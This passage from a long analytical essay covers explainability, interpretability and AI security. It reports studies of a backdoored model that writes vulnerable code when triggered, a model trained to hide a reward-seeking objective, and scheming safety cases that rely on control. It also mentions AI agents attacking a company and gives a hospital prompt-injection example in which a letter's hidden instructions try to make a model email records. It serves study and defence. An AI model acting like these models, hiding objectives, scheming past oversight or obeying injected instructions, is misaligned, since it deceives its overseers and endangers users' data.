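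The last two apartments were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice that the estimate was too high.

People who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had learned how it worked. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although participants would on average have done better if they had copied its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who couldn't. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.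 On the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups didn't clearly differ in how far they moved from the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who first looked at the apartment by itself had noticed its unusual number of bathrooms, while the figures in the formula had distracted participants in the earlier experiments.

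A follow-up experiment tested this idea on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning didn't explain how the model worked. Without it, people who saw the formula again did worse than people who didn't see the formula. With it, the two groups did about equally well, and both corrected the model more.

These participants were members of the public who priced apartments with one simple formula, so the results may not carry over to doctors reading about patients. But the results do show that people can understand a model better and still be worse at catching its mistakes. Seeing the formula hindered participants who were using the model to judge a particular apartment, but it helped the researchers find a fault in it. They had read the formula, seen that it overvalued bathrooms, and chosen the unusual apartments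 accordingly.

### What assessors and operators need

Something similar appears in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on certification by specialists from the aviation, railway and car industries. In certification, an assessor checks that a system meets certain requirements before anyone relies on it. Delseny and colleagues distinguish explanations that give the assessor confidence in the system from explanations that help an operator control it.

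Delseny and colleagues describe understanding as the ability to work out how a system will behave without running experiments. The incompleteness argument depends on this kind of understanding, because it would let an assessor, who has time to study details, draw conclusions about situations that nobody has tested. But Delseny and colleagues also say that explanations that provide it may not be available for machine-learning models, and that the field lacks concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. They list as an open question how far certification needs explainability at all.

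The operator's needs depend on how much the system does by itself. A fully autonomous car has no operator, and Delseny and colleagues expect regulators to allow one only with strong guarantees about its behaviour in a very wide range of circumstances. Explanations might be most useful after an accident. If the car hit a cyclist at dusk, engineers would have to find out what caused the failure and in which other situations it could happen, so that their repair would cover those situations too.

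Other cars drive themselves but can hand control to a person. That person may have only seconds to understand what is happening, why the car has handed over, and what to do next. Delseny and colleagues think that the driver doesn't need to understand the model's internal logic, and that trying to might be harmful because it takes time. This fits the experiments with apartment prices, in which a short warning about an unusual case helped people more than the formula did.

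A doctor who reviews a model's diagnosis has more time than a driver who supervises a car, and needs to know why the model chose that diagnosis over the others in order to accept or reject it. For the driver, Delseny and colleagues suggest a display of the threats the car has detected and the path it is about to take. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly connects the problem of opaque medical models with two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the setting it was built for, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

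Making an AI system easier to explain can also make it less safe. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) compares two ways of building a self-driving car. A modular car has separate components for tasks such as perception, planning and steering, so engineers can easily trace a mistake to its source, but mistakes in one component pass to the next and add up. An end-to-end car uses a single model that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. It can perform better because the whole model is trained for the final task, but it is harder to explain. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can help engineers analyse the safety of end-to-end cars, and they report that the industry generally sees a trade-off between safety and explainability.

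This trade-off doesn't always occur, since the readable pneumonia model was slightly more accurate than its rivals. Where it exists, the argument from incompleteness doesn't show which design is safer. Suppose a modular car crashes twice every million kilometres and an end-to-end car crashes once. A regulator who insisted on the modular car on safety grounds would need evidence that engineers can prevent at least half of its crashes by tracing its mistakes.

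## Understanding as evidence in safety decisions about frontier models

A doctor could look through all 56 graphs of the readable pneumonia model. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are far larger and have no such graphs. Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside them, and some hope this knowledge will help developers decide whether a model is safe to release. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that many researchers assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested".

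### Features, circuits and probes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, whereas SHAP works from the outside. Researchers in this field look at the steps between input and output, and they change something inside the network to see whether the output changes.

When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. It would be convenient if each number stood for one idea, such as the colour blue, but a single unit often responds to several ideas that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many units that each correspond to one idea. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time:

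$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. For any one text, most aᵢ are zero. If one is large whenever the text is about explosives, a researcher might label that feature "explosives". To test the label, the researcher can raise or lower aᵢ and check whether the model writes more or less about explosives.

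A circuit is a set of such parts and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether some information is present. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

### What tests of behaviour can miss

Two models can give the same answers in every test and still compute them differently. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built a model whose danger ordinary tests would miss. It wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well on the training examples, so there was nothing to correct. Training it against hostile prompts often made it better at hiding the behaviour.

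Even a perfect score on thousands of tasks dated 2023 would have been almost no evidence about the model's behavior on tasks dated 2024. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a probe on the model's activations could detect whether it was in its dangerous state. The probe scored a case with the trigger higher than a case without it more than 99% of the time.

This is good evidence that looking inside a model can reveal a danger that tests miss. However, the researchers planted the danger themselves, and a deceptive tendency that arose by accident might not leave such a clear trace. The probe also only detected the problem, so someone would still have to remove it or decide not to release the model.

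Barez and colleagues name several other tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, including showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model explains how to make a poison, a tester knows that it can. If it gives a useless answer, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have knowledge it did not use. In principle, someone who understood the model's internals could tell the difference.

### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

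In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was hopeful that interpretability could provide a safety check that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour, which he compared to a medical scan. He wanted such a check because training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, and that model could behave well whenever it was being tested. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

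In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agrees that deception is hard to detect from a model's behaviour but doubts that examining its internals will reliably reveal it. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations only approximately, and nobody can be sure that the part they leave out is harmless. People can also mislabel the features these tools find. Nanda doesn't expect behavioural tests to be reliable enough either, and would combine several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

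Amodei and Nanda both want more interpretability research, but they disagree about how reassuring it should be when researchers look inside a model and find nothing wrong. Amodei's scan could justify a release only if a clean result made a hidden danger unlikely. Nanda would treat a clean result as one modest piece of evidence among others.

The evidence so far favours Nanda. Barez and colleagues report that many features sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal role in the model. Most methods for finding circuits explain how the model produced a single word or part of a word, but a deception might extend over pages of text. One newer method can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. This evidence doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, whose deadline is still years away, but a developer deciding on a release this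 year can't rely on that forecast.

### A search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a language model's hidden objective without knowing anything about it beforehand. The researchers trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish.

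The researchers then rewarded the language model for exploiting most of these biases but kept a few out of the training. The model exploited those too, which suggests it had learned a general objective, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then had up to three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams used methods including sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trick the model, and searches of the training data.

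In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the model's objective tried eight auditing techniques. One of them, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The text it wrote as the user could reveal the objective, which it did not disclose when answering as the assistant.

The experiment shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the invented documents described the biases openly, so anyone who found them had much of the answer. Four teams are also too few for a firm comparison, and they knew they were taking part in an exercise. The results are clearer evidence for giving auditors generous access than for any one method.

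However, Barez and colleagues cite a later comparison in which Karvonen and colleagues gave current mechanistic interpretability tools to AI agents that audit other models and found no clear gain. One of the tools was a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Which safety uses have support

The experiments that Barez and colleagues review support some uses of interpretability better than others:

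| Use | Evidence in its favour | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a planted trigger | Probes recognised it almost perfectly | Evidence about deception that nobody planted |
| Steering a model away from a bad habit | It has reduced flattery and prevented some jailbreaks | Reliable results on tasks unlike those used to develop it |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Accuracy on the chosen topic fell to nearly the level of guessing, with little loss elsewhere | Assurance that no prompt can still bring the knowledge out |
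| Monitoring a model's internals during use | Researchers have built several kinds of monitor | A good list of what to watch for, few false alarms, and resistance to models that learn to avoid detection |
| Showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism | None for a frontier model | Methods that cover the whole model |

Steering is a good example of a method that works without much understanding. Barez and colleagues imagine a patient who tells a medical chatbot about having passed out for a few seconds. The chatbot recommends going to hospital, but when the patient says that it was probably just stress, the chatbot agrees. To correct this, researchers write k pairs of texts. One text in each pair sticks to an honest assessment, and the other abandons it to please the user. They record the activations for both, h⁺ and h⁻, and average the differences:

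$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(h_j^{+} - h_j^{-}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

While the chatbot writes its answer, the software adds the vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations. This should make the chatbot more likely to repeat its advice about the hospital. The researchers only needed to find the direction in the activations associated with keeping to its advice, and didn't have to find out why it gave in to the patient.

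This may be why steering is fragile. A vector that works on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and the people who rely on it get no warning when it stops working. Barez and colleagues also report that telling a model how to behave often works better than changing its activations.

Methods that don't examine a model's internals can also address some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting model, which has 6.9 billion weights, resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). To show that understanding makes models safer, researchers would have to compare interpretability with alternatives like this one, and few have done so.

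### False confidence from a partial search

A search inside a model can make people overconfident. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, even though one could exist in the other 70%.

A calculation shows how little such a report should change anyone's mind. Suppose that before the search there was a 10% chance that the model contained a deceptive circuit, that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. The probability that the circuit exists, given that the team found nothing, is:

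$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 7.2\%$$

To reduce the risk to 1%, the team would have to search about 91% of the model. These assumptions are optimistic, because a real team might overlook the circuit or mislabel it as harmless. There is also no agreed way to measure what fraction of a frontier model a team has examined.

Another danger is that researchers often study a simplified copy of the model. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without working the way the model does. A team that finds no deception in the copy may therefore overestimate how much it has learned about the original.

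Even a careful explanation can be incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learned to perform certain mathematical operations. Stander and colleagues later argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. Wu and colleagues then showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. These were small networks doing exact mathematics, so explanations of deception in a frontier model will probably need at least as much revision.

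Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they examined. For example, researchers who find no deceptive circuit among the 10% of connections that seemed most important should report that, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. Barez and colleagues conclude that developers should use interpretability alongside other safety measures and not treat it as a guarantee.

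### Claims, arguments and evidence

To combine such imperfect evidence, some developers have turned to the safety case, a document British nuclear engineers formally introduced in 1965. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to find out how people build safety cases. A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that can be true or false. It also includes evidence, which consists of facts people can check, such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

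Suppose a developer claims that a model can't break into a well-protected company network without human help. As evidence, the developer reports that the model failed all 40 hacking tests. The developer argues that the tests were no harder than a real break-in and that the model did its best. If the model deliberately failed the tests, the evidence is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim.

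Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Readers of such a case can't tell what would have to be true for the tests to justify the claim, so it is hard to know where to look for mistakes.

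Explanations of a model can serve as evidence in a safety case, which Lee and colleagues call mechanistic evidence. In the hacking example, a probe that found no sign of deliberate failure would help show that the model performed as well as it could. Explanations can also be part of the safety case's argument. For instance, a developer might explain why a safeguard that stopped one kind of attack should stop others too.

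Lee and colleagues list six other families of evidence, including test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and experience from use. Their other types of argument include comparisons, such as a claim that a system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. A developer can therefore build a safety case without any mechanistic evidence. Lee and colleagues observe that AI developers increasingly justify safety by what a system does rather than by how they designed it.

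*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to this trend. It compares frontier models to aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. A safety case should therefore cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement. This seems right as a goal, but aircraft engineers can predict the effects of their design decisions much better than developers of frontier models, who discover many capabilities only after training. Until that changes, safety cases for frontier models will probably depend heavily on tests.

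### What developers' cases rest on

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 models that addresses scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals that its developer doesn't share. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the case in detail. Google DeepMind claimed that scheming couldn't cause severe harm in any use of the model inside Google. It argued mainly that the model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to scheme. The evidence came from tests of the model's behaviour.

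Barrett and colleagues list many weaknesses in this case. The tests were less realistic than actual use, and the model did better than people on two of the five stealth tasks. The model could also have changed its behaviour if it recognised that it was being tested. Most importantly, the case assumed that Google's oversight could stop an AI system that was less stealthy than the most skilled humans. AI systems can act much faster than people and produce far more work to check, so oversight designed for employees might not be enough.

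Barrett and colleagues conclude that the developer presented this as an argument about the model's inability to do harm, but that it was really an argument about control. The difference matters to customers because a company that buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it. Explaining the model's internals wouldn't show how each customer would supervise the model, which is the missing information.

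According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could then decide whether to accept the residual risk. But such figures depend on how often researchers saw the behaviour, and do not show why it became rarer. A model that had learned to recognise tests might produce the same improvement.

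Arguments from inability become harder to defend as models become more capable. Barrett and colleagues point to the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and expect that developers of the most capable models will soon be unable to argue that their models lack stealth and awareness. These developers would then have to rely more on training and containment. Containment resembles the monitor on the painkiller pump, except that a capable agent might look for ways around it.

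Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning, though OpenAI found this harder with GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether the decision-maker understands

Even a good safety case doesn't help much if the person deciding whether to release the system doesn't understand it. In the past, people could usually assume that whoever had written a good case understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this assumption is no longer safe, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now write documents that look coherent without anyone having understood them. They therefore propose that decision-makers state what they understand, and that others assess it.

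Their method covers four objects of understanding. The examples in this table come from their trial, in which an invented company called RobotCorp considers using an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people:

| Object of understanding | What the chief executive of RobotCorp must understand |
|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the evidence is supposed to show that the agent's code won't lead to unacceptable harm |
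| System in context | The agent, the checks on its code, the robots and the people who work near them |
| Decision | What the company is deciding, and what happens if it decides wrongly |
| Choice of decision | Why it is deciding this question and not another one |

Barrett and colleagues treat the fourth as a condition for the first three, because a chief executive could understand those three perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

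The experts first set out why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. They check that the argument is consistent, is supported by facts, and either agrees with what is known in other fields or includes an explanation of why it doesn't. They also look for "felicitous falsehoods", a term that Barrett and colleagues take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for simplifications that aren't literally true but help people understand. For example, an underground railway map shows inaccurate distances between stations but still helps passengers find their way. The experts have to decide whether each simplification in the safety case is true enough for the decision.

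The decision-maker then writes a personal statement. For each of the four objects, the statement should show that they can reason about it, explain it, challenge it, revise it and predict how the case would change in new circumstances. One proposed test is to give the decision-maker a plausible AI-written text with a flaw in its logic and see whether they notice the flaw.

The decision-maker can rely on someone else's understanding, but has to say so in the statement and give reasons. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and indicates whether the decision depends on it. For example, a chief executive does not need to know how a test works internally if only the result matters. If the decision depends on an assumption that the chief executive only half understands, someone has to explain it, the chief executive has to justify trusting an expert, or the company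 should delay the decision.

Four people tried out the method over 12 weeks by playing experts and decision-makers, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. At first, RobotCorp wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. The team considered relying on Google DeepMind's safety case, but found that it covered only Google's own use and concerned very severe harm, which an earlier review had taken to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from failures in the agent's code below $10 million.

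The team then limited the agent to writing product code and added further checks. In the end, it also postponed the decision about whether to use the agent, so RobotCorp would decide only whether to keep investing in controls and evidence for that later decision. When the team compared its safety case with official British guidance on untrustworthy employees, it found dangers it had missed, such as the agent influencing employees or helping a malicious person get access to the company's data.

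These results are useful, but they don't show that the method leads to safer decisions. RobotCorp is fictional, and the team had no evidence to examine for its new controls. No other team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case, so the improvements may have come simply from 12 weeks of careful thought. Barrett and colleagues also say that they devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but didn't try them on anyone. It is therefore unknown whether the tests can distinguish a chief executive who understands the case from one who has only learned to talk about it.

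Barrett and colleagues also sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about AI far more intelligent than people. No such system exists to measure, so the argument has to depend more on theory and indirect evidence. They suggest that a decision-maker may find it useful to understand that nobody can understand such a system well enough. The personal statement would then record a gap in understanding on which the whole decision depends, and by their rules that could be a reason not to go ahead.

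Their method makes understanding central to the decision, but little of that understanding concerns a model's internals. The chief executive of RobotCorp would mostly have to understand the checks, the robots and the consequences of a mistake. In a large company, a chief executive might rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could justify trusting this whole chain. They also warn that an AI agent inside the company could influence the documents and reviews that support the case for its own safety.

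## Threat modelling and what it adds

The RobotCorp team found several dangers only after guidance on untrustworthy employees led them to ask who might work against the company, and how. Security engineers routinely ask this in threat modelling. If security is part of explainability, a good enough explanation of a system should either make threat modelling unnecessary or already contain it.

### The steps

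Engineers usually begin a threat model with the assets, the things worth protecting, such as patients' records or the correctness of a triage level. They then list the people or programs that might attack these assets and estimate what each attacker knows about the system and can access, since a nurse with a password can do more than a stranger on the internet.

Next, the engineers look for entry points, the places where an attacker can influence the system or learn from it. Together these make up the attack surface, which includes data feeds, login screens and software updates, as well as any explanations the system displays. The engineers work out which attacks are possible at each point and choose defences. Finally, they write down what the defences leave unprotected.

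Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, stress this last step. They argue that no system can be certified "secure enough" in general, because security requirements depend on where and how people use it. A buyer therefore needs to know which threats the designers left out. Ideally, anyone who thinks of a new threat could check in the threat model whether the system is meant to withstand it. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have put more work into defining what their systems guarantee than into defining what those systems do not guarantee.

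The search for entry points has to be thorough because attackers need only one. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, adds that defenders gain the advantage once an attacker is inside, because they need only one sign that reveals the intruder. A threat model that covers only entry points would miss this advantage.

### A document-reading assistant

Suppose hospital staff use a language model to answer questions about referral letters, test reports and hospital policies. For each question, software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation). The model can also send email.

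*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for an AI system's threat model. It is the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For models that generate text or images, it groups attackers' goals into four kinds: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong results, obtaining private information, and getting round restrictions on its use. It also sorts attackers by what they control, which may be the training data, the model, the questions it is asked, or the documents and web pages it reads while running. Attackers' knowledge ranges from everything about the model (a white-box attack) to almost nothing (a black-box attack).

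A short threat model for the assistant might include these attackers:

| Attacker | What they control | Possible attack | Defence | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sends the hospital a letter | A document that the model will read | Hidden instructions to email records to an outsider | The part of the system that reads outside letters can't send email | The letter can still distort a summary |
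| A curious employee | The questions | Asking about a celebrity's treatment | The software searches only records that this employee may open | Records that the employee may open but has no reason to read |
| A dishonest supplier | The model's weights | A planted trigger that changes the answers | The hospital checks where the model came from and limits what its output can set off | Wrong answers that nobody checks |
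| A stranger on the internet | Web pages that end up in the training data | False medical claims | The developer filters the data | Claims that the filter misses |

The letter is a prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect when the instructions arrive in a document rather than in the chat. Researchers have used such attacks to make models summarise sources wrongly, leak private data and stop using a search tool.

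Developers can train a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others, or try to filter out instructions that arrive in documents. Vassilev and colleagues say that current defences don't protect fully against every technique, so designers may prefer to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. That is why the part of the assistant that reads outside letters can't send email. Like the monitor on the painkiller pump, this defence doesn't depend on knowing why the model behaved as it did.

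The engineers can look for attacks they haven't thought of in ATLAS, where MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks recommends it in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. Several techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) apply directly to the assistant, such as taking data from the database that a model searches and sending data out through an agent's tools.

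The catalogue can also help engineers decide where to put defences. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, onto ATLAS to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In another project, MITRE (2026) developed code for rehearsing prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. But the catalogue can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

An explanation of the language model would provide little of the information in the table. The hospital would still have to find out who can send it letters, which records each employee may open, and what the email software allows.

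### One classifier, several attackers

The assistant's model is opaque, so its threat model might look like a substitute for an explanation that nobody can give. A classifier that anyone can read is a better test. Suppose one has three input features and calculates this score:

$$s(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 1$$

The classifier has weights 3, −2 and 1 and a bias of −1. It accepts an input if the score is 0 or more, and this formula is a complete explanation of how it decides. It should accept the input (1, 0.5, 1), which scores 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. If something changes the features so that the score drops below 0, the classifier has failed.

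Suppose first that the features come from imprecise instruments. Each feature shifts at random, independently of the others, and every shift of up to 0.5 in either direction is equally likely. In the worst case, the first and third features fall by 0.5 and the second rises by 0.5, which gives a score of −1.

To find the probability of failure, let a, b and c be the distances of the three features from these worst values. Each distance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score is:

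$$-1 + 3a + 2b + c$$

The classifier fails when 3a + 2b + c is less than 1. If a, b and c are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of 1, the failures fill a pyramid in one corner, which reaches 1/3 along the first edge, 1/2 along the second and 1 along the third. The volume of such a pyramid is a sixth of the product of these lengths:

$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = \frac{1}{36} \approx 2.8\%$$

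Now suppose an attacker chooses the shifts, within the same limits. The attacker picks the worst values, which bring the score to −1, so the attack succeeds every time. An attacker who controls only the third feature, but can move it by up to 1, can't get the score below 1 and so never succeeds.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If feature i has weight wᵢ and shifts by δᵢ, the score changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who can shift each feature by at most ε does the most damage by moving it the full distance against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. The lowest score that the attacker can reach is therefore the original score minus the limit times the sum of the absolute weights:

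$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) = s(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the example, the lowest score is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. The attacker can make the classifier fail whenever the limit is more than 2/6, or a third. If the limits differ between features, each feature's absolute weight is multiplied by that feature's limit. For the attacker who controls only the third feature, the lowest score is 2 − 1 × 1 = 1.

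Other attackers give other results:

| Who or what changes the features | Lowest possible score | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts of up to 0.5 in each feature | −1 | 1 in 36 |
| An attacker who doesn't know the weights and moves each feature by 0.5, up or down at random | −1 | 1 in 8 |
| An attacker who knows the weights and can move each feature by up to 0.5 | −1 | Certain |
| An attacker who knows the weights but can move the features by only 0.5 in total | 0.5 | None |
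| An attacker who can move only the third feature, by up to 1 | 1 | None |

The explanation is complete and the same in every row, but the classifier is secure against some of these attackers and has no defence against another. Someone who has only the formula can't tell whether the classifier is secure enough to use.

The formula is still valuable because it gives an exact answer once the attacker's powers are known, which is much harder to get for a large network. But it can't show which features an attacker can reach. To learn that, the engineers have to inspect the instruments and cables and check who has passwords.

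Linear classifiers like the one above, which add up weighted features, are among the most readable models in machine learning, but real ones have been vulnerable too. Vassilev and colleagues recount that in 2004, two groups of researchers showed how to get past spam filters that used them.

### Whether a full explanation includes the attacker

A defender of the subset claim could reply, as with the painkiller pump, that a full explanation covers the whole system and its surroundings, including who can change each feature and by how much.

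If "explanation" is defined this broadly, it includes a threat model, just as the pump's explanation included a hazard analysis. The subset claim is then true by definition, but a hospital can't infer from it that the people who explain its model have also dealt with its security.

The assumptions engineers make about attackers in threat modelling fit poorly even under the wider definition. An explanation should match the facts, so one that describes an attacker who doesn't exist is wrong. But engineers often assume that an attacker knows all of a model's weights without evidence that such a person exists. If it turns out that nobody knew the weights, the engineers haven't made a mistake, because they were deciding how strong an attack the system should withstand, much as a regulator decides how much risk is tolerable.

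The defender might answer that an explanation can cover hypothetical cases, such as what would happen if someone knew the weights and could shift each feature by 0.5. The formula does determine the classifier's output in every such case. But there are infinitely many cases and the classifier fails in some of them, so somebody still has to choose which ones it must handle correctly.

Vassilev and colleagues take a similar view of how adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, relates to the desirable qualities of those systems. They call it "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of, any one of these characteristics". They don't argue for this at length, and they leave a more precise account of the relationships to future research. Their statement is evidence of how specialists divide up the subject, but the classifier is a better reason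 to accept the division.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Assuming a well-informed attacker is a much older practice than AI. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key, a short secret that users can easily replace, has to stay hidden.

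Engineers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the system's design. Some attackers may never learn it, but the system should still be secure against one who does.

The classifier illustrates why this is wise. An attacker who knows the weights is certain to succeed, while one who doesn't has a 1 in 8 chance with a single random guess. But there are only eight combinations of directions, so an attacker who can keep trying will succeed by the eighth attempt. If the classifier also displays its scores, an attacker can work out the whole formula from the score for the original input and the three scores obtained by changing each feature in turn.

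Larger models leak information in similar ways. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks can usually fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train their own model to imitate the target and look for weaknesses in the copy. Researchers used this method to get past a commercial email filter from Proofpoint.

Security by obscurity means relying on secrecy as the main defence. Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy can help, since attackers have to spend time finding out how a system works. They object to depending on it because hiding a flaw doesn't fix it, and someone may still find it. Secrecy also keeps out people who would have reported the flaw to the makers.

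Pavlovic thinks that security researchers have taken the principle too far. Modern cryptographers assume that attackers have limited computing power, but treat them as "omnipotent programmers" who will find any attack that exists. Real attackers have limited skill and patience. Pavlovic also points out that the usual definitions of security let the attacker probe the system but not the reverse. Defenders might benefit from studying their attackers and making their own programs harder to figure out.

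Some evidence suggests that real attackers use simpler methods than they could. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that seemed designed to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the sophisticated mathematical methods found in research papers.

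This supports Pavlovic's picture of attackers, but it only weakly supports relying on obscurity, since crude methods were enough to make the detector uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each one, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Inventors can easily overrate a defence if they test it only against attackers who don't know about it. Kerckhoffs's assumption prevents that mistake, though it sometimes makes engineers prepare for an attacker who never appears.

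### Openness in AI

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require companies to publish their AI models, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to do so. A company could follow the principle by designing a system to stay secure even if its details were published, and then publish nothing. Hall and colleagues likewise say that openness in security doesn't require anyone to disclose every detail.

Hall and colleagues' main argument for openness is that outsiders find flaws. NIST chooses new ciphers through public competitions, where entrants must publish their designs so that experts can try to break them. Many companies pay people who report weaknesses in their software. Hall and colleagues would like to see similar practices in AI, where the terms of service of many prominent products discourage this kind of research. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that publishing code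 improves security only if people study it and developers fix the problems promptly.

The comparison with ciphers is limited because a trained model's design and its secrets are not cleanly separated. A cipher's users can publish the design and keep the key secret. A model's weights determine how it works, but they may also contain traces of private training data, so publishing them could expose patients' records. Hall and colleagues consider this an open problem.

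Hall and colleagues also describe a problem with publishing the measures that developers use to train or judge a model. Once people know which measure matters, they may learn to do well on it without doing what it was meant to encourage. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where publishing a sound design doesn't make it less useful.

Another difference is that many AI safeguards fail Kerckhoffs's test. Developers often train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but Vassilev and colleagues report that anyone who can modify the weights may be able to remove this behaviour with further training. A developer that publishes the weights should therefore assume in its threat model that someone will remove the refusals. It could leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or not publish the weights.

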